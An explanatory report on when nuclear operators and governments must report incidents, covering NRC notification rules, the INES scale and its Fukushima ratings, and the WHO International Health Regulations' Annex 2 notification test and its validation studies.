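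That record supports the notices less than it appears to. The notices can prompt inspections, but the NRC did not show how many inspections it would have missed without them, and by 2018 it was carrying out only four a year. The NEI's figure, that inspection teams follow just 1 per cent of these events, is also inconclusive, because even a 1 per cent chance can justify a call when missing an important event at a reactor could do so much harm.

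Notices of failed safeguards are useful even when no inspection follows, because they show which equipment is failing and how often. Most of this information comes from the written reports. Several operators told the NRC that they rely on the written reports to learn from other plants, whereas the telephone notices contain too little information to act on. If a telephone notice were no longer required, the information would therefore often still arrive later, in the written report.

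Clearer definitions can reduce trivial notices without abolishing a reporting category. The NRC used to receive hundreds of reports a year about the loss of emergency equipment, such as communications links or control-room displays. In 2014 it endorsed an NEI guide defining which losses were major enough to report, and the number fell to 50 to 60 a year.

The NRC has since moved towards the industry's position. Its draft study proposed dropping six of the telephone requirements, including the one for lost safety functions, which covers a containment out of service. Three of the six cover news releases, contaminated people taken to hospital and lost emergency equipment. Operators don't have to file written reports on these events, so without the telephone requirements they would not have had to report them to the NRC at all. The study estimated that the changes would save the industry only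 about $4 million in running costs over 1,431 reactor-years of remaining operation, or roughly $2,800 per reactor per year. It also assumed that Millstone would keep sending all its notices, because Connecticut may require them under its own rules.

In September 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor regulations, including an update to the reporting of non-emergency events (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The strongest argument for cutting the calls is that they take up operators' attention during an event, since the money at stake is trivial for a nuclear plant. Cuts are hardest to justify for calls that have no written report to replace them.

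### When a government must warn other countries

Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union did not at first disclose. The treaty applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel, among other things. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

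The government must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", which means at once, though the treaty sets no limit in hours. It can notify those countries directly or through the agency. The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The government must then promptly send whatever it knows that could help others protect themselves, such as the size of the release, the weather forecast and the measures it is taking. Here too it need not wait for certainty, since it can give an "assumed or established" cause and must supplement the information as the situation develops.

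The treaty leaves the hardest decision, whether an accident must be reported, to the country where it happened. It doesn't specify the radiation dose that makes a release significant or the probability that makes one "likely". The same leak might be reportable near a border but not in the middle of a large country, or might become reportable only when the wind changes. No outside body can rule during the accident that the country must report it. A cautious government could treat the word "may" as a reason to report early, but one that fears panic or embarrassment could wait for better measurements and say that it had complied.

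Council Decision 87/600/Euratom, adopted in 1987, set a more concrete trigger. A member state must notify the European Commission and the countries that may be affected when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own population in a radiological emergency. A government can dispute whether a release is significant, but it would struggle to hide an evacuation from neighbouring countries. The weakness is that if a government delays protective measures, its warning to other countries will also be late.

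Neither rule would have required the United States to tell other countries about the containment at Millstone, because there was no accident or release. Governments report such precursors to each other largely by choice, for instance through INES, the international scale for rating nuclear events.

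## How does the international nuclear event scale rate an event, and how well does it work?

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the seriousness of an event from 1 to 7. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devised it in 1990, after several accidents in the 1980s drew press coverage around the world. The aim was for governments everywhere to describe nuclear events in the same terms, much as seismologists do with earthquakes.

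INES does not require anyone to report an event. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), countries exchange ratings voluntarily, and the exchange is "not a formal reporting system". Each country decides which events its plants must report. Evacuation decisions depend on the emergency classes and the authorities, not on the rating. A government that refused to rate an accident would still have to warn its neighbours under the 1986 convention.

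The IAEA encourages governments to share any event at Level 2 or above, and any other event that attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), a directive from the US NRC to its own employees, usually gives the responsible office 48 hours to propose a rating. That period starts when staff decide that they can share the report, which can be later than the event itself. If the office needs longer to work out the consequences, it gives a provisional rating first.

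### Seven levels and three criteria

Each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no safety significance get Level 0.

| Level | Name | Release into the air (terabecquerels, iodine-131 equivalent) | Other events that reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | None |
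| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Dozens of deaths from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | More than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | None | A radiation burn; a near accident with no safeguards left |
| 2 | Incident | None | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
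| 1 | Anomaly | None | A member of the public receives more than the legal annual limit |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. Different radioactive substances do different amounts of harm, so the manual has a multiplier for each substance that converts an amount of it into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose.

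Raters must check an event against three criteria and use the highest result. One criterion is the effect on people and the environment. For large accidents, this depends on how much radioactive material escaped, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe. For smaller events, it depends on how many people were exposed and the doses they received. An event is Level 2 if one member of the public receives 20 millisieverts, and Level 3 if 15 people do.

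Another criterion is damage to the barriers inside a major facility. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated Level 5, although little radioactive material escaped. The manual gives a closely similar example in which more than 10 per cent of a reactor's fuel melts, but the containment holds and nobody off site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts. The melted fuel puts this accident at Level 5, even though its effect on people alone would put it at Level 0.

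### Rating an event in which nothing escaped

The third criterion, defence in depth, covers failures of safeguards. Cynthia Jones, an adviser at the NRC, explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown* that it concerns how well the safety provisions worked and "how close the event was to causing a problem". Without this criterion, nearly every precursor to an accident would be rated Level 0.

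Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. The event is Level 0 if the grid fails and all four start, or if one generator fails a routine test while the grid is working. But if staff discover that all four have been out of action for a month, the event is probably Level 3, provided the plant had no other protection. The rating is this high, even though the grid never failed and the reactor ran normally, because grid failures are common enough that an accident was quite likely. If the missing safeguard had protected against something much rarer, the rating would have been Level 1 or 2.

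The IAEA uses a simpler method for shut-down reactors and other nuclear facilities. The person rating the event works out how bad an accident would have been if every safeguard had failed, then counts the independent safeguards that remained.

| Safeguards left | Worst case is Level 5 to 7 | Worst case is Level 3 or 4 | Worst case is Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
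| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

As a rough guide, a safeguard should fail no more than about once in every 100 times the plant needs it. Two pumps count as two safeguards, unless both depend on a single power supply. Time to respond can also count as a safeguard. In one of the manual's examples, faulty pressure sensors close the valves that let cooling water circulate through a shut-down reactor. A week after shutdown, the fuel is cool enough that staff have ten hours to reopen the valves or add water by other means, so the event is rated Level 0. The same fault is rated Level 3 if it happens soon after shutdown, when staff have much less time.

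The rating can go up by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, if procedures were inadequate or if staff neglected safety, for instance by running equipment for longer than the rules allowed. It cannot go above Level 3 unless the event had actual consequences. Rating an event takes judgement, especially in deciding whether safeguards are independent, so two competent people could rate the same event differently. Still, the method places near misses on the same scale as disasters, which neither materiality nor the 1986 convention does.

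### The Fukushima calculation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. On 12 April the Japanese government published two estimates of the radioactive material released into the air. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), based its estimate on an analysis of the state of the reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate government body, worked backwards from radiation measurements. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), released by METI, NISA's parent ministry, gives both estimates, with figures for Chernobyl. The table shows them in terabecquerels.

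| | Fukushima (NISA) | Fukushima (NSC) | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 × 40 | 244,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total, iodine-131 equivalent | 374,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

The manual's multiplier for caesium-137 is 40, so the 6,100 terabecquerels of caesium that NISA estimated count as 244,000 of iodine. Adding the 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine in the same estimate gives 374,000. Caesium made up less than 5 per cent of the estimated radioactivity but about two thirds of the total that decides the rating.

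Level 7 starts at about 50,000 terabecquerels. NISA's total was more than seven times that threshold and the NSC's more than twelve times, so both gave the same rating despite differing by a factor of 1.7. NISA's estimate would have reached Level 7 even without the caesium.

The rating caused confusion because Fukushima and Chernobyl are both at Level 7, the highest level, although by these figures Fukushima released 7 to 12 per cent as much as Chernobyl. If the scale had further levels, each starting at ten times the release of the one below, Level 8 would start at about 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at about 5 million. Chernobyl would be at Level 9, and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8, depending on the estimate.

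### From Level 4 to Level 7 in a month

NISA initially rated the accident Level 4 on 12 March. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority put it at Level 6, and later that month a report for the campaign group Greenpeace argued for Level 7.

On 18 March NISA moved to Level 5, rating each of the three damaged reactors separately. It rated a loss of cooling at reactor 4's spent fuel pool Level 3, as Dalton reported in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (2011). On 12 April it replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single Level 7, according to NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*.

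The level rose mainly because NISA estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, and it did not publish that estimate until April. Damage to a reactor's fuel can justify Level 5 at most, so NISA needed the estimate to go higher. Combining the reactors did not raise the level, since a third of the estimated release, or about 125,000 terabecquerels, would be enough for Level 7 on its own.

To the public, the change in rating looked like a sudden turn for the worse. AESJ's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, a statement from Japan's society of nuclear scientists and engineers, tried to correct this impression by pointing out that conditions at the plant had not changed in those days and that radiation nearby was gradually falling. The accident therefore reached the top of the scale while the immediate danger was receding, a month too late for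 the rating to serve as a warning.

In May 2012 Denis Flory, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, told a conference in Madrid that INES had not played its part as a communications tool during the Fukushima-Daiichi accident (Dalton 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). He said the agency was preparing further guidance on severe accidents.

### Provisional ratings and the new guidance

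The manual already allowed provisional ratings. When a large release had not yet happened but still might, the rating was supposed to reflect what had occurred so far. That is a cautious way to record past events, but it can mislead people while an accident is getting worse, because the rating tends to start low and rise.

The IAEA published the new guidance in October 2014 as *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. It calls for a provisional rating to reflect the best judgement of the final outcome. It also reconstructs what the Japanese authorities could have known in the first days. With no cooling, the event clearly rated Level 3 for defence in depth. The state of the fuel could have meant anything from Level 0 to Level 5, and the release anything from Level 0 to Level 7. The final rating could therefore have been anywhere from Level 3 to Level 7.

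In such a case, the IAEA now advises governments to give a range or to describe the event as "at least" a certain level. Once it was clear that fuel had melted at Fukushima, the authorities could have announced "at least Level 5". If cooling has failed across a reactor, Level 5 is likely to be a better estimate than Level 4, because most of the fuel will probably melt. When several reactors on one site release radioactive material because of the same event, the government should add the releases together and give one rating. It should explain every change to the rating, including whether the accident has changed or only the information about it.

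This is a clear improvement, because people who hear "at least Level 5" know that worse may follow, whereas a plain "Level 5" suggests that someone has measured the accident. But the guidance encourages early provisional ratings during severe accidents while also warning that changing a rating, up or down, damages trust. An official who takes that warning seriously may wait too long. A wide range is also not much use to the public, and the IAEA accepts that early on it may be better to give no rating and concentrate on what people should do.

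A provisional rating can last a long time. METI planned to have an expert committee decide the official Fukushima rating after investigators had established the causes. *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, a later reference sheet from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still describes the accident as "provisionally evaluated" at Level 7.

The manual has changed more slowly. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organizations reviewed a draft revision that took account of Fukushima and added a chapter on communicating with the public (IAEA, 2018). In January 2026, the NRC's directive still named the 2008 edition as its handbook.

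### Missing and inconsistent ratings

Researchers who want to use INES to study nuclear risk have struggled to find enough ratings. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They found INES ratings for only 72 (41 per cent). They also complained that the IAEA did not publish a historical database of ratings.

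The gap arises partly because INES did not exist before 1990 and does not cover purely industrial accidents, such as a broken turbine that leaves the reactor unaffected, however much they cost. But a public list of past ratings would cost little to publish, and without one outsiders cannot easily check whether governments treat similar events alike.

Wheatley and colleagues also compared the ratings with the cost of each accident, including clean-up, evacuation, lost property and a value of $6 million for each death. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents. For the levels to be consistent with the costs, Fukushima would have to be rated between Level 10 and Level 11.

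Cost is a questionable test of the scale, though, because it depends on wind direction, population density and the success of protective measures, which the IAEA deliberately leaves out of its ratings for the largest accidents. The same release could cost far more near a city than in a desert. The comparison is more useful as a warning against taking "Level 7" as a measure of the total harm.

The geophysicist David Smythe wanted to replace the upper part of the scale with something closer to earthquake magnitude. In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale* (2011), he objected that INES stops at Level 7, that it is a public relations tool and that it confuses magnitude with intensity. An earthquake's magnitude is its size, while its intensity is how strongly it shakes a particular place. INES combines both kinds of measure. The manual's examples of Level 5 include a reactor fire that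 released around 2,000 terabecquerels, a core melt that released almost nothing, and an abandoned hospital radiation source that killed four people.

Smythe's magnitude depends only on the release into the air:

*M* = log<sub>10</sub>(20*R*)

Here *R* is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Smythe chose the factor of 20 so that 500 terabecquerels, the top of INES Level 4, gives a magnitude of exactly 4.0. He estimated Fukushima's release at 1,592,000 terabecquerels, which gives 7.5, and Chernobyl's at 5.2 million, which gives 8.0. The scale has no upper limit, and small changes in an estimate change the result only slightly. NISA's April 2011 figure would have given 6.9 and the NSC's 7.1.

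This would have been a better way to compare the two accidents. It would not have helped much in the first week, when nobody had a reliable figure for *R*, and it cannot rate a near miss.

Smythe's historical results are less convincing than his formula. He rated 33 events from about 60 years on his scale, but 20 of them came from one British site, Sellafield, whose releases are unusually well documented. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union scored far higher than the rest. He concluded that the world should expect such a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years and that INES conceals this.

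But Smythe's figure for Three Mile Island is 3.7 million terabecquerels, more than twice his figure for Fukushima. That is hard to reconcile with the similar core melt described in the manual, where the release was orders of magnitude below the threshold for Level 4. Without Three Mile Island, three catastrophes remain, or one every 20 years. By Smythe's count, accidents rated Level 6 or above on INES have occurred at the same frequency.

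The IAEA generally defends INES by saying that nobody should use it to compare the safety of plants or countries, because countries differ in which minor events they make public and serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics. This is a good answer to anyone who ranks countries by their number of Level 1 events, but it does not fully answer the complaint about inconsistency, because the scale is meant to give a level the same meaning in every country. If two Level 7 accidents can differ by a factor of ten, the rating has to be explained each time, as the Japanese government found.

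### When a country rates itself

The country where an event happens is responsible for rating it. That country usually has the best information, but it also has the most to lose from a high rating. During the Fukushima accident the IAEA could do little about this, since its job was only to relay what governments told it. In September 2011 its member states endorsed a plan that allowed it to analyse accidents and predict how they might develop, but its 2014 guidance still leaves the rating to the affected country.

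Japan's early ratings were too low, but officials may not have kept them low on purpose. The plant's instruments had lost power, and the release was hard to estimate. But NISA was part of a ministry that also promoted nuclear power, and experts abroad with less information came closer to the final rating. An outside body able to publish its own provisional rating would at least have made the disagreement official.

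The IAEA might not be the ideal body for this. Smythe, like Wheatley and colleagues, points to a conflict of interest, because the agency both promotes nuclear energy and works on its safety. Smythe goes too far in calling it a trade association, since its members are governments, but many of them have nuclear industries to protect.

Ratings also come under pressure inside countries. The IAEA warns that operators may underrate events and regulators may overrate them. The pressure grows when companies treat ratings as a measure of performance. People can then spend far longer arguing over whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1 than its importance justifies, even though the public is told it was minor either way.

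Some countries have required plants to report only events rated Level 1 or above. This makes INES a reporting trigger that depends on judgement, and an operator that does the rating could avoid a report by choosing Level 0. The IAEA lists keeping reporting rules separate from the scale as good practice. It also finds consistent ratings hardest to achieve at the boundary between Levels 0 and 1.

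## When must a country notify the World Health Organization?

Governments must notify the WHO of an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), whereas they can choose whether to share an INES rating with other countries. The International Health Regulations (IHR) impose this duty and bind every WHO member state that does not opt out, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*. Each of the 197 parties has an office, its National IHR Focal Point, that the WHO can contact at any hour.

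Before the 2005 revision, countries had to report only certain named diseases, which was little help against a new one such as SARS in 2003. Now they must report events of any origin, including contaminated food, chemical spills and radiation releases. If a notice concerns radiation, the WHO must immediately inform the IAEA.

### Three groups and four questions

The Annex 2 instrument is a one-page flow chart with a list of guiding questions. The current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). An official first sorts the event into one of three groups.

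| Group | What belongs to it | What the country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Always notifiable | Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, SARS | Notify the WHO, even of a single case |
| Always assessed | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, and diseases of special local concern such as dengue | Answer the four questions |
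| Everything else of potential international concern | Other diseases and events, including those of unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

The first group is a bright-line trigger because countries don't have to judge whether a single case of smallpox is important. The other two groups require judgement, which the four questions are meant to guide.

| Question | Examples of what counts as a yes |
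|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | There are many cases for that place and season; health workers are falling ill; the country needs outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown; patients are sicker than expected; the country had eliminated the disease |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | There are linked cases abroad; the disease is spreading locally and a patient recently travelled abroad |
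| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions before; the source may be an exported food; foreign officials or journalists are asking about it |

A country must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, no matter which two. This is true of 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers. A country must therefore report an industrial disaster that could never cross a border if it is both serious and unusual, or a mild, familiar illness if it is likely to spread abroad and disrupt trade.

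Under some of the guidance, whether a country must notify depends on more than the disease. A country that needs outside help can count the event as serious for that reason alone, so the same outbreak might be notifiable in a poor country and not in a rich one. Enquiries from foreign journalists can also be enough to answer yes to the fourth question. This fits one purpose of the IHR, which is to prevent unnecessary interference with travel and trade, because the WHO can correct a false rumour more easily if it already has the facts.

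### Two days to assess, one day to notify

National authorities must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains that a country has 24 hours after the assessment to notify the WHO. A country should therefore notify the WHO of an urgent event within 72 hours of its national authorities receiving the report.

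The final deadline runs from a decision, as it does for a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The IHR also limit the time for making that decision, whereas a US company need only avoid "unreasonable delay". Earlier in the process, local health workers must pass on what they know "immediately", but the IHR set no number of hours. A country also cannot assess an outbreak that no clinic has noticed.

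### An invented outbreak

Suppose a hospital in a mining town admits six people with severe pneumonia in ten days, and two of them die. One of the six is a nurse who had treated the others. Tests for influenza and the other usual causes are negative. The hospital's report reaches the health ministry at 10:00 on Monday.

Nobody has confirmed a disease from the always-notifiable group, so the ministry has to answer the questions. There are only six cases, but the sick nurse is a reason to call the impact serious. The unknown cause makes the event unusual, so the ministry has two yes answers and must notify the WHO.

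The question about international spread is harder to answer. The nurse probably caught the disease from a patient, and another patient had returned from abroad three weeks earlier. The guidance treats that combination as a warning sign, though the trip may have been a coincidence. Whether an official answers yes depends on how cautious they are, but either answer leads to the same result in this case.

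The ministry must finish its assessment by 10:00 on Wednesday and notify the WHO by 10:00 on Thursday at the latest. If it decides at 16:00 on Monday, the notice is due by 16:00 on Tuesday. It does not have to wait until it knows the cause. After the first notice, it must keep reporting new information, such as laboratory results, case numbers and the measures it is taking. If the laboratory finds a new subtype of influenza before the ministry has finished its assessment, the ministry must notify the WHO regardless of the answers to the four questions.

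Suppose instead that the town reports a third more dengue than is normal for the season, with no unusually severe cases. An official might answer yes to international spread, because many miners commute across a nearby border, and no to the other three questions. With only one yes, the ministry does not have to notify the WHO yet, but it must reassess when it knows more. If patients later start dying at an unusual rate, the answer on serious impact also becomes yes, and the ministry must notify the WHO.

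If a miner from the first outbreak falls ill in a neighbouring country, that country must also, as far as practicable, inform the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of the imported case.

### Consulting the WHO when the facts are unclear

When officials know too little to answer the questions, Article 8 of the IHR lets their country tell the WHO about the event in confidence, ask which health measures would be appropriate and request help assessing the evidence. In the original text, a country "may" do this, but the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should".

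The WHO may make what it learns in a consultation generally available to other countries only in certain cases, such as when a PHEIC has been declared, international spread is confirmed, or there is evidence that the country lacks the capacity to stop the disease spreading further. It must consult the country before sharing the information. It may then inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

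Formal notices have the same protection, so consulting gives a country no extra secrecy, but it does let the country ask for advice before deciding whether the event may be a PHEIC. A government could misuse Article 8 by consulting about an event it ought to notify, much as a company could misuse Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. This would do less damage than silence, because the WHO would know about the event and could press for more information.

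### Who declares the emergency

A country must notify the WHO of an event that *may* constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC.

The Director-General must consider the information from the country, the Annex 2 instrument, the scientific evidence and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. He must also consult the country where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he seeks the committee's view and then decides, and the country cannot veto his decision. Under INES, by contrast, the country that had the accident also decides how serious it was.

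Most events that countries report never become PHEICs. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, the WHO had posted 24 US-reported events on a secure website for governments by December 2011. Half involved influenza, and the others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner), and an oil spill. In those years the WHO declared only one PHEIC, for the 2009 influenza pandemic. Reporting an event does not mean declaring an international emergency, which should make it easier for officials to report early.

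The Director-General can also act on very incomplete information. On 17 May 2026 he declared a PHEIC over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more people, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Uganda's capital. Eight of the first 13 samples from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than the number of confirmed cases.

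This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening the Emergency Committee, as WHO (2026) noted three days later. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. By 17 November, the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The decision not to wait for better figures looks right in hindsight. But the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected the outbreak, and reporting deadlines cannot recover that lost time.

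### Would different officials make the same decision?

Because the four questions call for judgement, two countries could answer them differently for the same event. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how often this happens. They asked the focal points of 193 countries to assess short descriptions of ten invented events, and 142 (74 per cent) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the focal points answered the four questions and decided whether the IHR required notification.

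Seven public health experts assessed the same ten events, and the researchers accepted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it. The experts considered five events notifiable and four not notifiable, but did not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

The median focal point correctly identified four of the five notifiable events (a sensitivity of 80 per cent) but ruled out only two of the four that did not require notification (a specificity of 50 per cent). Between 76 and 91 per cent of focal points agreed with the experts on each notifiable event, compared with 42 to 60 per cent on each of the others.

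Officials agreed most when the answer was common sense. They readily recognized that arsenic in drinking water is serious, and that a SARS-like illness killing health workers is serious and unusual. They were almost evenly split on whether the SARS-like illness, which resembles the outbreak in the mining town, posed a significant risk of international spread. Most still concluded that they had to report it, because their other answers were enough to require notification.

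The harder events lacked a clear threshold or fell outside the usual idea of an outbreak.

| Invented event | What divided people |
|---|---|
| A moderate rise in dengue cases | How large a rise has to be before it is serious |
| Bacteria resistant to all antibiotics | Whether resistance is still unexpected when it is increasing everywhere |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | Whether an animal disease that rarely infects people is a serious threat to public health |
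| An accidental explosion | Whether to report it at all, although officials agreed that it posed no risk of spread or trade restrictions |

Haustein and colleagues suggest more specific criteria for common events and a clearer definition of "significant risk". Numerical thresholds would probably help with dengue, where health authorities know roughly how many cases to expect. They would help less with new threats, since nobody can set a normal level for a disease that has never occurred.

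Nearly two thirds of the officials (64 per cent) also disregarded the two-question test at least once, by reporting an event with fewer than two yes answers or not reporting one with two or more. If they had always followed the test, the median official would have ruled out only one of the four unnecessary reports instead of two, with no significant gain in sensitivity. Some officials were evidently using their own judgement to correct for a test that is too easy to pass.

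The survey used imaginary events, so it shows what officials think they should report rather than what their governments would allow. Participants may also have felt that it was more respectable to report too much than too little. The WHO funded the study and employed two of its five authors, although the results are less flattering than that might suggest. The paper also cites an audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information for the WHO. If officials can recognize most notifiable events on paper, that shortfall probably has another cause, perhaps weak surveillance or political pressure.

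### How the chart performs on real events

Ten events are too few to measure the chart's accuracy. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) therefore applied the chart to 175 real events, including new pathogens, increases in known diseases and new forms of drug resistance. One investigator answered the four questions using only what was known at the time. Three experts, who did not see his answers, judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

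| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more yes answers | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Fewer than two | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The chart flagged 44 of the 46 important events, a sensitivity of about 96 per cent. It excluded only 49 of the other 129, a specificity of 38 per cent. About 65 of every 100 notices would have been unnecessary.

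Whether the chart is worth using depends again on *M*, the loss from a missed event, and *N*, the loss from a needless notice. Using it is better than reporting nothing if 44*M* is greater than 80*N*, so *M* only has to be about twice *N*. An epidemic that catches other countries unprepared does far more harm than two unnecessary reports.

The same figures suggest that the chart may even be too strict. Reporting the remaining 51 events as well would have caught two more important ones and added 49 needless notices. Reporting every event of this kind would therefore be worthwhile if *M* were more than about 25 times *N*, which is easy to believe. The argument weakens as countries send more notices, and Edelstein and colleagues accept the chart's low specificity only because countries were sending few.

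The study also compared the investigator's answer to each question with the experts' later view. The two agreed on trade and travel restrictions for 96 per cent of events, on international spread for 81 per cent, on unusualness for 58 per cent and on seriousness for only 50 per cent. The study suggests tightening the questions about unusualness and seriousness first if the WHO ever needs fewer notices. But the vagueness of those questions also allows the chart to cover threats its designers didn't foresee, so a narrower definition of "unusual" could exclude the events that matter most.

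The sample covers only infectious diseases, many of them from rich countries with good surveillance. It provides no evidence about chemical or radiation accidents, for which officials find the chart less helpful. In a separate survey of 133 focal points in 2009 and 2010, 95 per cent said the chart was always or usually useful for deciding whether to report. Eighty-four per cent considered it fully relevant to SARS, but only 45 per cent considered it fully relevant to chemical contamination and 27 per cent to infections in animals.

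That survey also found that nearly nine in ten focal points thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could send a notice. A short deadline is hard to meet if the person who knows about the outbreak has to reach a minister at the weekend. The nuclear rules avoid this by letting the person in charge of the plant declare the emergency.

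More recent evidence suggests that countries do use the chart. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76 per cent of respondents who had ever notified the WHO of a possible PHEIC said they had based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify the WHO of one. The second figure may be too low, because few officials would want to admit to breaching international law. One respondent who had decided not to notify gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

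### A new level above the PHEIC

Critics have long complained that the Director-General's decision to declare a PHEIC is all or nothing. The WHO had the same label for COVID-19 as for outbreaks confined to a few countries, and no formal level for an event that was worrying but did not yet meet the definition.

In June 2024 the WHO's member states agreed on amendments that deal with half of this complaint. They added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which came into force on 19 September 2025. To qualify, an event must be a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease and meet four further conditions:

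- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are overwhelmed, because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria. He can declare it at the same time as a PHEIC.

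The new "pandemic emergency" level mainly signals severity. It does not change the two-answer test for notification, and the Director-General's temporary recommendations are no more binding than in any other PHEIC. The amended rules on access to medicines and vaccines apply to all PHEICs, including pandemic emergencies. A separate Pandemic Agreement is meant to attach further duties to the new level.

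Member states rejected a proposal for an early action alert, a lower level of warning for events that fall short of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This alert would arguably have been more useful than a higher level, because it could help governments when the evidence is still thin. Most governments will already know that an outbreak is serious by the time it threatens health systems in several countries. However, some governments might respond to even a mild alert with travel bans, which would give countries another reason not to report.

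The 2026 Ebola outbreak was the first test of the new system. In May the Director-General determined that it was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and the WHO assessed the risk as high in the region and low globally. By 18 November, when he decided that it was still a PHEIC, confirmed cases in the Congo had risen from eight to more than 11,000. The category stayed the same because it depends largely on the threat to other countries. The updated recommendations issued on 27 November (WHO, 2026) give governments more to act on than the category does.

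### Who rejected the amendments

Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments. The United States did so on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025) presented the decision as a defence of American interests. Argentina, Israel and Italy also appear to have had political objections, mostly about national sovereignty. The other seven (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed parliamentary approval first, and they can withdraw their rejections once they have it.

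The amendments were not due to take effect for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia until 19 September 2026, because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the waiting period for new amendments from 24 months to 12.

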